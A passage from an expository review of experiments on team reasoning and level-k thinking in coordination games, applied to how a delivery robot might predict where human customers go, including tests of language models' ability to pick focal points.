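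Most students chose as team reasoners would in some games and as level-k reasoners would in others. Individuals differed by more than chance would explain, but they showed no sign of forming separate types, except perhaps for a minority of under 10 per cent who always chose as team reasoners would. A designer can therefore predict a customer's choices better from the features of the game than from a fixed judgement about what kind of person the customer is, at least within a group as uniform as these students.

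If more than a third of people choose the third option and the rest split evenly between the paired options, an agent meets the most people by choosing the third option too. In the game with (10, 9), (9, 10) and (8, 8), an agent at the third option would have met 43.7 per cent of students, against roughly 28 per cent at either of the others. Only 21 of the 63 pairs of students matched in this game, the rate that random choice would produce, whereas 26 pairs matched in the game with (8, 7), where nearly everybody ignored the third option. People coordinate worst when they are divided between the two ways of reasoning, and an agent that knows the shares can help most in those cases.

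### Games in which a mismatch costs something

In all the games so far, a mismatch pays nothing whichever option a player chose. Bardsley and Ule tested games with identical interests in which a mismatch could also bring losses, which varied with the option. Such losses can make the two accounts predict different choices. In the two-door building, meeting is worth 10 at the north door and 6 at the south door. Suppose that anyone who goes north and misses the other now loses 12, perhaps because the north door is a long way from the road. A level-1 player who thinks the partner is equally likely to be at either door expects (10 − 12)/2, or −1, from going north and 3 from going south, and so goes south. Higher-level players do the same. A team reasoner still goes north, because meeting there is best for both. In this example, the two accounts predict different choices when a player who misses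 the other at the north door loses more than 4.

Bardsley and Ule's results were inconsistent with people best-responding to a random partner, and team reasoning was the most common behaviour. When they made the coordination task more difficult, some people did seem to respond to randomness, but the effect was small, and neither account explained some of the variation. The results suggest that people don't give up on the best joint plan merely because it carries a risk, which is good news for a designer whose robot might waste a person's time. But the players shared a single ranking of the outcomes, so we can learn little from the results about games with both a risk of loss and a conflict of interest.

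Colman and colleagues tested team reasoning against cognitive hierarchy theory with larger payoff tables, which gave each player three or four options and included payoffs for mismatches. They found some evidence of team reasoning, but Faillo and colleagues note that a large proportion of people behaved like level-0 or level-1 players, and suspect that the tables were too demanding. If they are right, level-1 choices in a complicated task may show only that people have stopped thinking about their partner. In such tasks, an agent should then expect people to choose options with a high average payoff.

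### Dividing things instead of matching

Many tasks that people share with machines involve dividing work or space rather than choosing the same place. In 2013 Andrea Isoni, Anders Poulsen, Robert Sugden and Kei Tsutsui presented coordination problems as bargaining over a table. Two players had bases on opposite sides of a grid, with valuable discs scattered between them, and each separately claimed discs. If both claimed the same disc, neither earned anything. Otherwise, each kept what they had claimed.

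In some layouts, players could follow the rule of claiming the discs nearest to them. They often did, and earned more on average than in layouts where the discs were equally far from both bases. The rule still helped when it gave one player £6 and the other £5, but less than when it gave both £5. The smaller benefit is hard to reconcile with team reasoning, and the fact that the rule still helped contradicts the level-k model of Crawford and colleagues. Isoni and his co-authors suggest several reasons why spatial cues may hold up better than labels such as X and Y, including that the cues are part of the act of claiming and that nearness may remind people of ownership.

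Isoni and colleagues (2025), in *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games*, ran a variant of this experiment in which the accounts' predictions differ more sharply. They kept the layouts, but a disc claimed by both players was lost without affecting the others. Whatever the partner does, a player then earns at least as much by claiming every disc as by any other choice. Level-k players above level 0 therefore claim everything, and if both do so, both earn nothing. Team reasoners try to ensure that exactly one player claims each disc and that the shares are as equal as possible.

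The 100 participants were students and others from the University of East Anglia. Depending on the layout, between 35 and 63 per cent claimed every disc, and more than half did so in only 4 of the 24 layouts. Most of the others claimed one of the two shares in the fairest possible split. Players also favoured discs on their own side, which made up 55.5 per cent of their claims in the layouts with a spatial cue, against 32.4 per cent for discs on the far side.

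This is evidence of something other than best-response reasoning, but some people may have left discs for their partner out of politeness. Pairs also obtained an average of 43.4 per cent of the total value with the spatial cue, only slightly more than the 39.6 per cent they obtained without it. Two players who each claimed half of the discs at random would have obtained 50 per cent. The people who claimed everything lowered the average, and they were more common when the possible shares were very unequal. In the layouts where one player had to get £10 and the other £1, pairs obtained only 26.8 per cent of the value.

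On these figures, a robot designed to maximise only the total value would have done best by claiming nothing. With all the layouts pooled, more than half of the players in each role claimed a disc in any given position, so any disc the robot claimed was more likely to be lost than saved. A robot designed to split the value equally would have had to accept some of those losses.

### Virtual bargaining

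Jennifer Misyak and Nick Chater (2014) offered another way to settle what is best for a pair whose interests diverge. In their account, virtual bargaining, each player asks what the two would agree to if they could talk and make a binding deal, and then does their part in that deal. Isoni and colleagues treat this as one interpretation of team reasoning, alongside Bacharach's. It is listed separately here because it can lead to different choices when the players' interests conflict.

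Virtual bargaining takes into account what each player would get without a deal. Suppose a handover at the left door is worth 10 to the robot's operator and 5 to the customer, and one at the right door is worth 6 and 7. If they miss each other, the operator gets nothing, but the customer can collect the parcel from a depot, which is worth 4 to the customer. In one standard model of bargaining, due to John Nash, the players choose the deal that gives the largest product of their gains over having no deal. The left door gives (10 − 0) × (5 − 4) = 10 and the right door gives (6 − 0) × (7 − 4) = 18, so they would agree on the right door. Without the depot, the products would be 50 and 42, and they would agree on the left door.

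A team reasoner who adds up the payoffs goes left in both cases, since 15 is more than 13. Level-1 players miss each other in both cases, because the robot goes to the door it prefers and the customer goes to the other door.

Virtual bargaining has the advantage for a designer that the customer only needs to imagine a reasonable deal, without feeling part of a team with the robot. It also gives the agent a reason not to impose a plan that raises the total payoff at the customer's expense. However, the designer would have to estimate what the customer would get without a deal, and the customer might not know what the operator would get.

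Virtual bargaining doesn't explain why labels fail to coordinate people when payoffs are slightly unequal. Two people who could talk would surely settle on X in the ten-cent game rather than risk earning nothing, so virtual bargaining also predicts that players who can't talk will choose X. The bargaining-table results cannot show that people use virtual bargaining either, because giving each player the nearest discs is attractive on both interpretations of team reasoning. Virtual bargaining is most useful for scoring plans once there is reason to think that people are looking for a joint solution.

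### Choosing an account from the payoffs

For each payoff feature, the table shows whether team reasoning or level-k better fits people's choices. A "unique option" is the only option that players can single out by its payoffs or label, when the others are interchangeable.

| Payoff feature | Account favoured | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| All options pay the same and one label stands out | Team reasoning, though level-k often agrees | Strong that people use the label, weaker on how they reason; well-known alternatives can distract them |
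| Two options, and each player prefers a different one | Level-k, with a level 0 that leans towards its own payoff | Strong for matching tasks, but spatial cues keep some of their force in bargaining displays |
| Unique option pays both players the same and the others pay unequally | Team reasoning | Strong, from several experiments, but weaker if the unique option is worse for both |
| Unique option is worse for both, and the others pay both players the same | Level-k | Fairly strong in Trento, though most people in an earlier Amsterdam experiment chose the unique option |
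| Unique option is more unequal than the others | Neither; few people choose it | Moderate, from a handful of games |
| Interests are identical but a mismatch brings losses | Team reasoning | Moderate, from one set of experiments |
| Players divide a surplus item by item | Team reasoning or virtual bargaining for roughly half of people, best response for the rest | Limited, from one experiment with 100 people |

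## Predicting choices in a task the person has never seen

Even if a robot is given the exact value of each handover, it may not be able to tell which door will stand out to the customer. If nobody has recorded where people go in that building, the designer has to find this out some other way, and team reasoning and level-k require different information.

To predict a choice with level-k reasoning, the designer needs to know what a naive person would choose. When all the doors pay the same, the designer only needs to know which door naive people choose most often. To predict a choice with team reasoning, the designer needs to know which features both people will notice and which one they will treat as the rule for matching.

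*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal condition for a unique focal point, which shows why a list of features is not enough. The paper groups options that stand out equally. If exactly one group contains only one option, that option is the focal point. If several groups do, the players must also agree on which of those options stands out most.

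In one experiment, people in Nottingham tried to choose the same place as each other from Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. Ontario is the only one outside the United States, and Florida is probably the best known to British holidaymakers. A designer who notices both features still has to predict which one people will use. People chose Florida by a large margin. Level-k predicts this if Florida was even slightly more popular than the other places among people choosing for themselves.

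### Picking, guessing and coordinating

That question comes from experiments by Bardsley and colleagues, who measured naive choice separately from coordination. They gave fourteen multiple-choice questions to people in Amsterdam and another fourteen to people in Nottingham, under three sets of instructions. Pickers simply chose an option, guessers tried to name the option a random partner would choose, and coordinators tried to choose the same option as their partner.

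In level-k terms, pickers show what level 0 does, and guessers act as level-1 players. If cognitive hierarchy theory is right, coordinators should mostly give the same answers as guessers, since each level responds to the most common choice of the levels below. If people team-reason, coordinators may choose an option that few people would pick for themselves, because it gives the pair a better rule for coordinating.

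In Amsterdam, the normalised coordination index (where 1 is chance) averaged 1.12 for pickers, 1.27 for guessers and 1.85 for coordinators, according to Aharon and colleagues. In Nottingham, the averages were 1.20, 1.98 and 2.18. Trying to coordinate helped people in Amsterdam much more than trying to guess, while guessers in Nottingham matched nearly as often as coordinators. This fits team reasoning in Amsterdam and cognitive hierarchy theory in Nottingham, but only loosely, because the index measures how concentrated the answers are, and two groups with the same score can concentrate on different options.

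Aharon and colleagues also used the language model GPT-5.2 to classify each option by what made it stand out. In Amsterdam, pickers and guessers leaned towards options that were extreme in some way, such as the largest or smallest. Coordinators shifted towards the only option that lacked a property the others shared. This shift is hard to explain if coordinators were only responding to what people would pick.

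Both experiments included Hi-Lo games in which the labels gave no help. As team reasoning predicts, most people in Amsterdam chose the option that stood alone, even though matching on it paid less. In Nottingham, choices were close to random, which fits neither team reasoning nor level-k.

Bardsley and colleagues used questionnaire evidence to interpret the difference, and concluded that how people reason depends on the context of the decision. Perhaps the questions about holidays, weekends and prizes in the Nottingham set led people to ask what is popular, which would not help them choose when only payoffs distinguish the options. But the experiments used different questions and different people, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered. For a designer, the finding means that a model's good predictions in one setting are weak evidence that it will predict well in another,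 even when the payoffs have the same structure.

### Whether naive choices carry over between games

A designer who adopts level-k would like to measure level 0 once and use it in many tasks. Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden (2014), in *How Portable Is Level-0 Behavior?*, tested whether this is possible. They showed 280 students at the University of East Anglia rows of four or eight boxes, each with a word, symbol or picture inside. Every row had an odd one out, such as "love" among "hate", "detest" and "dislike".

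The students used these rows to play coordination, discoordination, and hide-and-seek games. In a discoordination game, both players win if they choose different boxes. In hide and seek, the seeker wins if the boxes match and the hider wins if they don't. The payoffs don't favor any box in any role, so a naive player who responds only to what is in the boxes should choose the same way in every game.

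This let Hargreaves Heap and colleagues infer what level 0 does instead of guessing. If level-k is correct, coordinators above level 0 choose whatever level 0 chooses most often. Coordinators overwhelmingly chose the odd box, so level 0 must favour it too, and the predictions for the other roles follow. A level-1 seeker looks in the odd box because level-0 hiders are most likely to be there. A level-1 hider avoids it because level-0 seekers look there, and a level-2 hider avoids it because level-1 seekers do. A level-3 hider chooses the odd box, expecting level-2 seekers to look elsewhere because level-1 hiders avoid it.

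The table shows which levels should choose the odd box in each role, and how often the students chose it.

| Role | Levels predicted to choose the odd box | Share choosing it, four boxes | Share choosing it, eight boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | All above level 0 | 79.0% | 76.0% |
| Discoordinator | 2 and 4 | 22.8% | 15.4% |
| Hider | 3 and 4 | 15.0% | 8.6% |
| Seeker | 1 and 4 | 27.5% | 25.3% |

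Across the discoordinator, hider and seeker rows, levels 1, 2 and 3 each appear once and level 4 appears three times. So if everybody is at one of these levels, and each level is as common in one role as in another, the average share across the three roles must be at least a third. The observed average was 21.8 per cent with four boxes and 16.4 per cent with eight. Allowing for mistakes at the rate the coordinators' choices imply lowers the minimum only to 31.0 and 27.6 per cent.

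Level-k also predicts that the number of boxes will hardly matter, since a player at a given level either chooses the odd box or avoids it. But discoordinators chose the odd box 7.4 percentage points more often with four boxes than with eight, and hiders chose it 6.4 points more often. Mistakes are too rare to explain those gaps.

These results conflict with an earlier success for level-k. In 2007, Vincent Crawford and Nagore Iriberri fitted a level-k model to hide-and-seek games that Ariel Rubinstein and others had run. In most of these games, players chose from a row of letters such as A, B, A, A. Both hiders and seekers tended to choose the A in the middle, seekers even more than hiders. The model reproduces this pattern if level 0 favours the two ends of the row. Hargreaves Heap and colleagues object that people who played coordination games with the same rows chose the B, so level 0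 would have to favour the B in one game and the ends in another.

They also checked how easily the model could have fitted other results. They counted 18 patterns that the choices of hiders and seekers could have formed, and found that plausible versions of the model could produce seven of them, or 39 per cent. The model's fit to the actual pattern is therefore only weak evidence for it.

Defenders of level-k can question the premise that a naive player behaves the same way in every role. Crawford and two co-authors describe level 0 as a "strategically naïve initial assessment of others' likely responses to the game", and a player can be naive about a game and still know that they are hiding. That player might avoid the odd box on impulse, without thinking about how the seeker reasons. Hargreaves Heap and colleagues allow that a general definition of this kind may be possible. But it would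 give level 0 some of the strategic awareness that the theory is supposed to explain.

The dispute is about where the reasoning starts. Hargreaves Heap and colleagues acknowledge that other experiments support the idea that people respond to one another step by step. Those experiments tracked what information players looked up or analysed how they justified their choices. Hargreaves Heap and colleagues did not test cognitive hierarchy theory, though they say it is also difficult to find a level 0 for that theory that carries over between tasks.

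The delivery robot's handover is a coordination game, and people's choices in other coordination games seem to be a good guide to what they will do. In 35 of the 36 rows, coordinators chose the box designed to be odd more often than any other. Records of where people hide things, or look for things that others have hidden, would be a poor guide. A robot that learned from the seekers would predict that only about a quarter of people go to the odd box, but more than three quarters do when they are trying to meet.

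### Writing the rules by hand

The most direct way to supply the missing input is to write down what makes an option stand out. Aharon and colleagues use four properties that Sarit Kraus, Jeffrey Rosenschein and Maier Fenster discussed in 2000. An option is *unique* if it is the only one with some feature, and a *uniqueness complement* if it is the only one without some feature. An option is *central* if the others lie symmetrically around it, and *extreme* if it has the most or the least of something.

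A program can check these properties without any data about people, so the rules are easy to apply and inspect. But they can favor different options in the same building. In a row of five doors, one may be the only red one, another the only one without a sign, another the widest, and another in the middle. The designer then needs to rank the rules. In one of their tests, Aharon and colleagues told language models to prefer the unique option, then the extreme, then the central, and finally the uniqueness complement. Coordinators in Amsterdam had moved towards the uniqueness complement, which this order ranks last.

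The other difficulty is deciding which properties count. One Nottingham question offered the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000. Many language models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number in the list, which applies the uniqueness rule correctly. Few people would notice this, and the most common answer among guessers was 2000. Any set of options has countless properties like this, so a hand-written rule works only if its designer restricts it to properties that people notice, and the same is true of team reasoning.

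Designers can often judge this well, as 35 of the 36 rows suggest. In the remaining row, Hargreaves Heap and colleagues expected Kabul to stand out among four place names, but 17 of the 40 coordinators chose Venice and only 10 chose Kabul. They had also designed every row to contain one obvious oddity, whereas architects seldom design sets of doors that way.

### Learning from people's choices

A designer can record many choices and train a classifier to predict new ones. Inon Zuckerman, Sarit Kraus and Jeffrey Rosenschein proposed this method, called focal point learning, in 2011 to improve coordination between people and machines. For the delivery robot, the training data could describe each door by Kraus's properties and facts such as its distance from the street, and record which door people went to. The classifier would then estimate how much each property matters, so the designer wouldn't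 have to rank them.

The designer can collect data by asking people to pick an option or by asking them to match each other's choices. Pickers' answers measure level 0, so the designer still needs a model of reasoning to predict what the same people would choose when trying to match. The two sets of answers can differ greatly. When the Nottingham options were to win champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing, the normalised index was 1.46 for pickers and 4.33 for coordinators, out of a possible 5. Coordinators overwhelmingly chose money, while pickers followed their own tastes. A classifier trained on coordinators' answers predicts the choice directly, so within the range of its training data the designer doesn't have to decide between level-k and team reasoning.

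Team reasoning and level-k become useful again when the task or the people differ from those in a classifier's training data. A classifier trained only on choices between doors has no basis for predicting choices between holiday destinations, and one trained on people in one city may have learned that city's habits.

A designer can learn the effects of payoffs in the same way. Faillo and colleagues did this on a small scale when they ran a regression on their Trento games that assumes neither team reasoning nor level-k. With enough data, a designer could train a neural network on people's first moves in thousands of different payoff tables. First moves are the right data for a robot that meets each customer once, because players who get feedback adapt to their partners.

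If such a network predicted choices in new tables better than either account, it would show that people respond to something both accounts leave out. The strong effect of equal payoffs in Trento already suggests this. The network's success would not show that either account is wrong about how some people reason, because a network could also do well by learning when people use each kind of reasoning. And since a payoff table contains no labels, the network could not help predict which door people will choose in a building where all the doors are worth the same.

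### Asking a language model

Language models are trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so they may already have learned what people find salient, and a designer can query one without collecting any data. Aharon and colleagues tested more than 20 models on the 28 questions from Amsterdam and Nottingham. They asked each model each question 90 times, 30 in each of three random orders. Their main analysis covers seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: three of Meta's Llama models, two of Alibaba's Qwen models and OpenAI's GPT-oss in two sizes.

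Without special prompting, the models gave matching answers to the picking questions more often than people did. This advantage narrowed when the task was to guess or coordinate. The models remained competitive with the Amsterdam participants, but the Nottingham participants clearly did better than the models. Models from the same family did better together than the mixed group of seven. On the Nottingham coordination questions, the Llama models scored 2.50 among themselves and the Qwen models 2.14, compared with 2.18 for people.

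These scores measure how well models match other models, and models can agree on an option that people avoid. On the question about Florida and Ontario, Aharon and colleagues found that the models had trouble choosing and tended to take whichever option came first. When the prompt recommended an option entirely different from the others, the models almost always chose Ontario. Their index on the coordination version was then 2.86, nearly identical to people's 2.88, but most people chose Florida, so a robot that went to Ontario would have failed to meet them. With the same prompt, the models chose "win nothing" on the question about prizes, where people chose money.

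A more relevant test mixes the two groups. Aharon and colleagues compared a sample of people's answers with a sample drawn from the combined answers of people and GPT-oss-120B, the larger of the GPT-oss models. The table shows how much the normalised index on the coordination questions changed when they added the model's answers. A negative number means that matching became less common.

| Prompt | Amsterdam | Nottingham |
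|---|---|---|
| Plain instructions | −0.54 | −0.87 |
| Choose the option most different from the others | +0.01 | −1.04 |
| Apply Kraus's four properties | −0.06 | −0.66 |
| Answer as a person from the city | −0.09 | −0.49 |

These figures also give a rough upper limit on how often the model matched a person. If half the combined answers came from the model, about half of all pairs contain a person and the model, a quarter contain two people, and a quarter contain two answers from the model. With plain instructions in Nottingham, the combined index was about 1.31 (2.18 less 0.87). Pairs of people scored 2.18, and pairs of answers from the model cannot score below 1 on average. The mixed pairs therefore scored at most 2 × 1.31 − (2.18 + 1)/2, or about 1.03, barely above chance. For the prompt about the city, the same calculation gives a limit of about 1.8, still below the score for pairs of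 people.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the model because the plain instructions described its partner as another language model. Models often reported choosing the first option because another model would do the same. That is a reasonable guess about a model but not about a person, and the strategy failed even between models when they saw the options in different orders.

The models also favoured different features from those people favoured. In Nottingham, people's answers reflected most of Kraus's properties, while GPT-oss-120B's answers concentrated on central options. A robot with this bias would tend to wait at the middle door, regardless of what hung over the other doors.

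Aharon and colleagues ran the GPT-oss models at low, medium and high reasoning settings and found that more reasoning brought no clear improvement in how well the models' answers matched, and sometimes a decline. At the higher settings, GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate rationale and then picked the first option in the list. Level-k offers one explanation. When payoffs are equal, higher levels copy the lower ones, so a model that starts from the wrong idea of what stands out will keep the wrong answer however long it reasons, unless the designer corrects the starting point.

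A prompt about culture came closest to doing so. It told the model that it was in Nottingham (or Amsterdam) with a human partner from the same city, and that it should choose what the two of them would like as people from there. With this prompt, the mixed group of models matched each other at least as well as people did in both cities. On a question about the best-known times of the week, the people who guessed or coordinated overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, and the models chose it in nearly every run.

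The prompt did not help with Florida, and it sometimes led the models to rely on facts that were too local. On the question about years, GPT-oss-120B at its high reasoning setting often chose 1978, the year the football club Nottingham Forest won the league. On a question about colours it chose red, the club's colour. The prompt both named a city and replaced the other language model with a human partner, so some of the gain may have come just from telling the model that it had to match a person.

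The human answers have been public since 2010, so the models may have been trained on them. What stands out to people in Nottingham may also have changed since then, and Aharon and colleagues caution that their benchmark reflects specific groups of people at specific times. The models' failures on Florida and on money suggest that they were not simply recalling the published answers. This evidence is weaker for the culture prompt, because naming the city could help a model recall a study carried out there. Putting new questions to people and models at the same time would remove these doubts.

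Aharon and colleagues also tried a task with no list of options. They gave models a map centred on the place where a search for a missing hiker began and asked for the point where the hiker was likely to be found. Over 65 real cases, the best of four prompts about salient terrain reduced the average error by only 11 metres. In the 36 cases where GPT-5.5 judged that the hiker had ended up near a feature such as a trail junction or a lake, the average error fell from 2,580 to 2,410 metres. But GPT-5.5 made this judgement with the hiker's true location marked on the map, so a search team could not sort cases this way in advance. A lost hiker also may not be trying to coordinate with anyone.

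### A rule, a trained agent and a language model on the same task

In one task, a hand-written rule, an agent trained on people's choices and a language model all had to coordinate with the same people. In 2020, Dor Mizrahi, Inon Zuckerman and Ilan Laufer published the choices of 93 university students in a version of the bargaining table. Two players each assign every disc on a board to themselves or to the other player. If they agree on a disc, the player they chose receives its value. If they disagree, both lose a fifth of its value.

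Aharon and colleagues recalculated the payoffs from these data and added a language model. The table shows the total payoffs over all the games when different agents took one seat and a student's choices filled the other.

| Agent | Agent's payoff | Student's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another student | 23.8 | 27.6 | 51.5 |
| Rule: give each disc to the nearest player | 31.7 | 33.9 | 65.6 |
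| Rule: claim every disc | 37.5 | −11.1 | 26.4 |
| Agent trained on the choices of 38 other students | 36.1 | 16.0 | 52.1 |
| Language model | 29.1 | 31.7 | 60.8 |

The rule about the nearest player gave the highest total, including in the other seat (75.7, against 61.3 for the language model). It also earned more for the agent than the language model did. The trained agent earned more for itself than either, because Mizrahi and his co-authors had trained it to maximise its own payoff, and most of its gain came at the student's expense. Its low total reflects that goal and is not evidence that learning from people predicts them badly.

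The size of the language model affected the student's score more than the model's own. With plain instructions, the smaller and larger GPT-oss models both earned about 28.5, but the student earned 18.8 with the smaller model and 32.0 with the larger one. A designer who looked only at the agent's score would have missed this difference. More reasoning did not improve the result here either.

The designers of the nearest-player rule knew to use distance because it is an obvious cue on a board with two bases. The rule would lose that advantage in many buildings. Kraus's properties gave no such clear guidance on the Nottingham questions, and a robot that followed the uniqueness rule could have chosen Ontario.

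## Partners of unknown background and their view of a machine partner

Naming the customer's city in a prompt helped language models choose as people there did, but a robot that delivers to a hotel or an airport will often not know where its customer comes from. Different features of the building may stand out to this customer than to the people whose choices the designer has studied, and the customer may also reason differently or hold different beliefs about their partner. All three differences matter in both team reasoning and level-k, but at different points.

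| What the robot does not know | Where it enters level-k | Where it enters team reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| What stands out to the customer | The choice of the level-0 player | The plans that the customer thinks both can follow |
| How the customer reasons | The number of steps they take | Whether they identify with the pair |
| What they believe about the robot | The level and the naive habits they attribute to it | How likely they think it is to do its part |

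*Coordination and Sophistication* (Alaoui, Janezic and Penta, 2022) gives the example of an American and a British driver who approach each other and must each choose a side of the road. If neither knows where the other comes from, each will probably follow their own country's rule, and they will collide. If they learn each other's nationality, neither rule is obvious any longer, so they lose a false focal point without gaining a new one. A robot in this position can rely on the mix of drivers instead of a rule of its own. If it knows that 80 per cent of the drivers on that road are British, it can keep left and pass four in five of them safely.

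Beliefs about the robot work differently in the two accounts. In the building with two side doors worth 10 and a back door worth 9, a level-k customer goes to a side door whether they think the robot chooses at random or reasons ten steps ahead. But their beliefs about what the robot does without strategic reasoning can matter, just as the sign over the back door did. For example, a customer who thinks robots tend to go to ramps may choose a back door that has one.

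A team-reasoning customer needs to know whether the robot will do its part. The earlier calculation for partners who may not team-reason showed that a customer who doubts this enough goes to a side door too.

### Students and other people

Nearly all experiments on team reasoning and level-k used students. Jackson and Xing (2014) recruited people through the online labour market Amazon Mechanical Turk for their coordination and bargaining games with focal points, because they thought students might not be representative. Dai, Zheng and Zizzo (2020), in *Theories of reasoning and focal point play with a matched non-student sample*, ran what they describe as the first test of whether the two accounts predict the choices of students and non-students equally well.

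The study compared 42 students at Renmin University in Beijing with 62 Chinese tax administrators attending a week's training there. Each person played four games with a pie of three slices, which the computer rotated at random so that players could not use position as a label. The payoffs were those of four of the Trento games multiplied by ten, in yuan (100 yuan was about $15), so the results can also be roughly compared with those of the Italian students. The table shows how many people in each group chose the third option, which team reasoning predicts.

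| Paired options | Third option | Students, Trento | Students, Beijing | Tax administrators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10) and (10, 10) | (9, 8) | 11.9% | 19% | 18% |
| (10, 9) and (9, 10) | (8, 7) | 1.6% | 7% | 10% |
| (10, 10) and (10, 10) | (9, 9) | 13.5% | 26% | 21% |
| (10, 9) and (9, 10) | (8, 8) | 43.7% | 48% | 24% |

In the first three games, the two Chinese groups did not differ significantly and mostly behaved as level-k predicts. In the last game, where only the third option pays both players the same, the students chose that option twice as often as the administrators (p = 0.013). This finding is borderline, because a standard correction for four comparisons would require a p-value below 0.0125. Age does not seem to explain the difference, since older administrators chose no differently from younger ones. Dai and colleagues suggest that equal payoffs may encourage team reasoning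 more in students, or that the administrators had their own view of how colleagues would regard giving up money for equality.

If the difference is real, it matters to a robot, but a designer who compared only how often people match each other would miss it. In the last game, two random students would match 36 per cent of the time and two random administrators 34 per cent. But a robot that chose the third slice would have matched 48 per cent of the students and only 24 per cent of the administrators. With either of the other slices, it would have matched about 38 per cent of the administrators.

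Dai and colleagues chose professionals who resemble students, reasoning that if even these groups differed, less similar ones would too. The similarity they found in three games is therefore weak evidence about, for example, retired people or people with little schooling. Evidence from the guessing game is mixed. Dai and colleagues cite one study in which students reasoned more steps ahead than other people, though the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for age, and another that found similar levels of reasoning in both groups.

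These games also contained no useful labels, so they test how people reason but not what stands out to them. People in Beijing and Trento may respond similarly to payoffs and still disagree about which of five cities is the obvious choice. A designer with a limited budget for a new country should probably spend it on measuring salience there.

### Whether people identify with the pair

Team reasoning, unlike level-k, depends on people identifying with the group. Thom, Afzal and Gold (2022) used this difference in *Testing team reasoning* to look for direct evidence of team reasoning.

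In their online experiment, 632 British and American students played with an unknown partner. Each of ten questions showed six cards with their values face up. Every card also had a pattern on its back that only the computer could see, and the computer shuffled the cards separately for each player. Players earned money only if both chose the same card. When the cards were five 10s and a 9, a team reasoner should take the 9, for the same reason as the back door.

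Thom and colleagues measured identification with seven pictures of two circles, ranging from separate to almost completely overlapping. People picked the picture that best described them and their partner. Those who identified more closely with their partner more often chose as team reasoners would, but the correlation was only 0.18, so differences in identification account for about 3 per cent of the variation in people's choices.

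Thom and colleagues also tried to create a sense of shared identity. Before the game, half of the students counted words such as "we" and "our" in a text. Their instructions said that they and "your partner" had the same nationality and favoured the same candidate in the 2016 US presidential election, and a single die roll decided whether both had their winnings tripled. The other half counted words such as "they", read about "the other person" and had separate rolls. The first group did not differ significantly from the second in closeness (3.28 against 3.12) or in the number of team-reasoning choices (4.82 against 4.94 out of 10). Closeness was measured only after the games, so an early effect could have faded. Still, these results suggest that a robot may gain little by saying "we" to its customers.

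In a second experiment, at Royal Holloway, near London, 220 participants played with either a friend who had come with them or a stranger they had met before playing. Friends reported feeling much closer than strangers did (4.53 against 2.20), but they made about as many team-reasoning choices (10.0 against 9.6 out of 20) and agreed on 4.6 cards, against 5.2 for strangers. Closeness correlated with team-reasoning choices among strangers (0.25) but not among friends.

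Thom and colleagues suggest that friends tried to predict each other instead. Participants rated how much they cared about matching rather than the size of the prize, and how much they thought their partner did. The two ratings correlated at 0.63 among friends and 0.34 among strangers. The friends predicted poorly, since people's ratings of their friends did not correlate positively with the friends' ratings of themselves. A robot that tries to get to know its customer could make the same mistake if it relies on an unchecked impression.

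Thom and colleagues grouped people by their pattern of choices and classed 46 per cent of strangers as team reasoners and 40 per cent as choosing the highest payoff. Among friends, the shares were 21 and 59 per cent. They planned this analysis after seeing the results, and the two conditions had nearly the same average score, so the difference between friends and strangers is less certain than these shares suggest. The figures for strangers are more reliable because the online experiment gave similar ones (40 and 45 per cent).

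Strangers felt little closeness to each other, but many still chose as team reasoners would. A customer who feels no bond with a delivery robot might do the same. The robot also does not always need to know how a customer reasons. When laboratory participants chose among three 10s, a 9 and two 8s, 52 per cent took a 10 and 39 per cent took the 9. An agent that took a 10 would have matched only about 17 per cent of them, because their choices were split across three cards, so it would have done better to take the 9.

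### Partners who think they differ in ability

People adjust their reasoning to the partner they think they have. In a 2012 guessing-game experiment, students named lower numbers against graduate students than against undergraduates, as if they expected graduate students to think further ahead. Alaoui and colleagues asked whether such beliefs could help people coordinate when there is no focal point.

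The game is like the earlier X-Y games. One option pays the first player r and the second player 50, the other pays them 50 and r, and a mismatch pays nothing. In the model, a player goes back and forth between the options while thinking, and stops when another step would take more effort than it could be worth. If r is 70, a player inclined towards their own favourite could gain at most 50 by changing their mind, whereas a player inclined towards the other option could gain up to 70. Players are therefore more likely to stop thinking at their own favourite.

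Two players who consider each other equally able will both choose their own favourites and fail to coordinate. If they agree that one of them is the better thinker, that player assumes the other's reasoning stopped at their own favourite, so both choose the option the less able player prefers. This works even if they are wrong about who is more able, as long as they agree.

To test this, Alaoui and colleagues gave 183 people at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona a reasoning test. They labelled the 106 highest scorers "High" and the 43 lowest "Low", and told each player their own label and their partner's. The table shows how often people chose their own favourite.

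| Player | Partner | r = 51 | r = 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 54.4% | 67.9% |
| High | Low | 34.9% | 36.8% |
| Low | Low | 53.5% | 60.5% |
| Low | High | 62.8% | 60.5% |

The High players gave way much more often to Low partners, and the Low players did not change their choices significantly, as the model predicts. But the gain in coordination was small. Based on these shares, a High and a Low player would match 54 per cent of the time when r is 51 and 53 per cent when it is 70, compared with 44 to 50 per cent for two players with the same label and 50 per cent for two people tossing coins.

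An agent can coordinate better if it knows how people respond to its label. If customers regard a robot as at least as able as they are, it should go to the customer's favourite, because between 53 and 68 per cent of players chose their own favourite in that situation. If a customer who is confident in their own ability takes the robot for a simple machine, the robot should go to its own preferred option, because about 64 per cent of High players gave way to Low partners.

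Alaoui and colleagues ran another game to rule out a rival explanation, that the less able player simply gets to commit first. In this game, the model predicts that High players will insist on their favourite more often against Low partners than against High partners. In the version where this prediction applies, they did so 25 per cent of the time against Low partners and 23 per cent against High partners, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. The result counts against the rival explanation, which predicts that they will insist less often against Low partners, but it adds little support for the model.

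Labels mattered much less when both players wanted the same outcome. In one such game, the Stag Hunt, a risky option paid 50 each if both players chose it and nothing to a player who chose it alone, while a safe option always paid 30. Between 75 and 81 per cent took the risk, whatever the labels. A level-1 player, who assumes the partner chooses at random, would expect 25 from the risky option and choose the safe one, so most people chose as team reasoners would. When the prize rose to 70, Low players took the risk 88 per cent of the time with each other and 74 per cent with High partners, a difference that just missed statistical significance.

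### What people expect a machine to do

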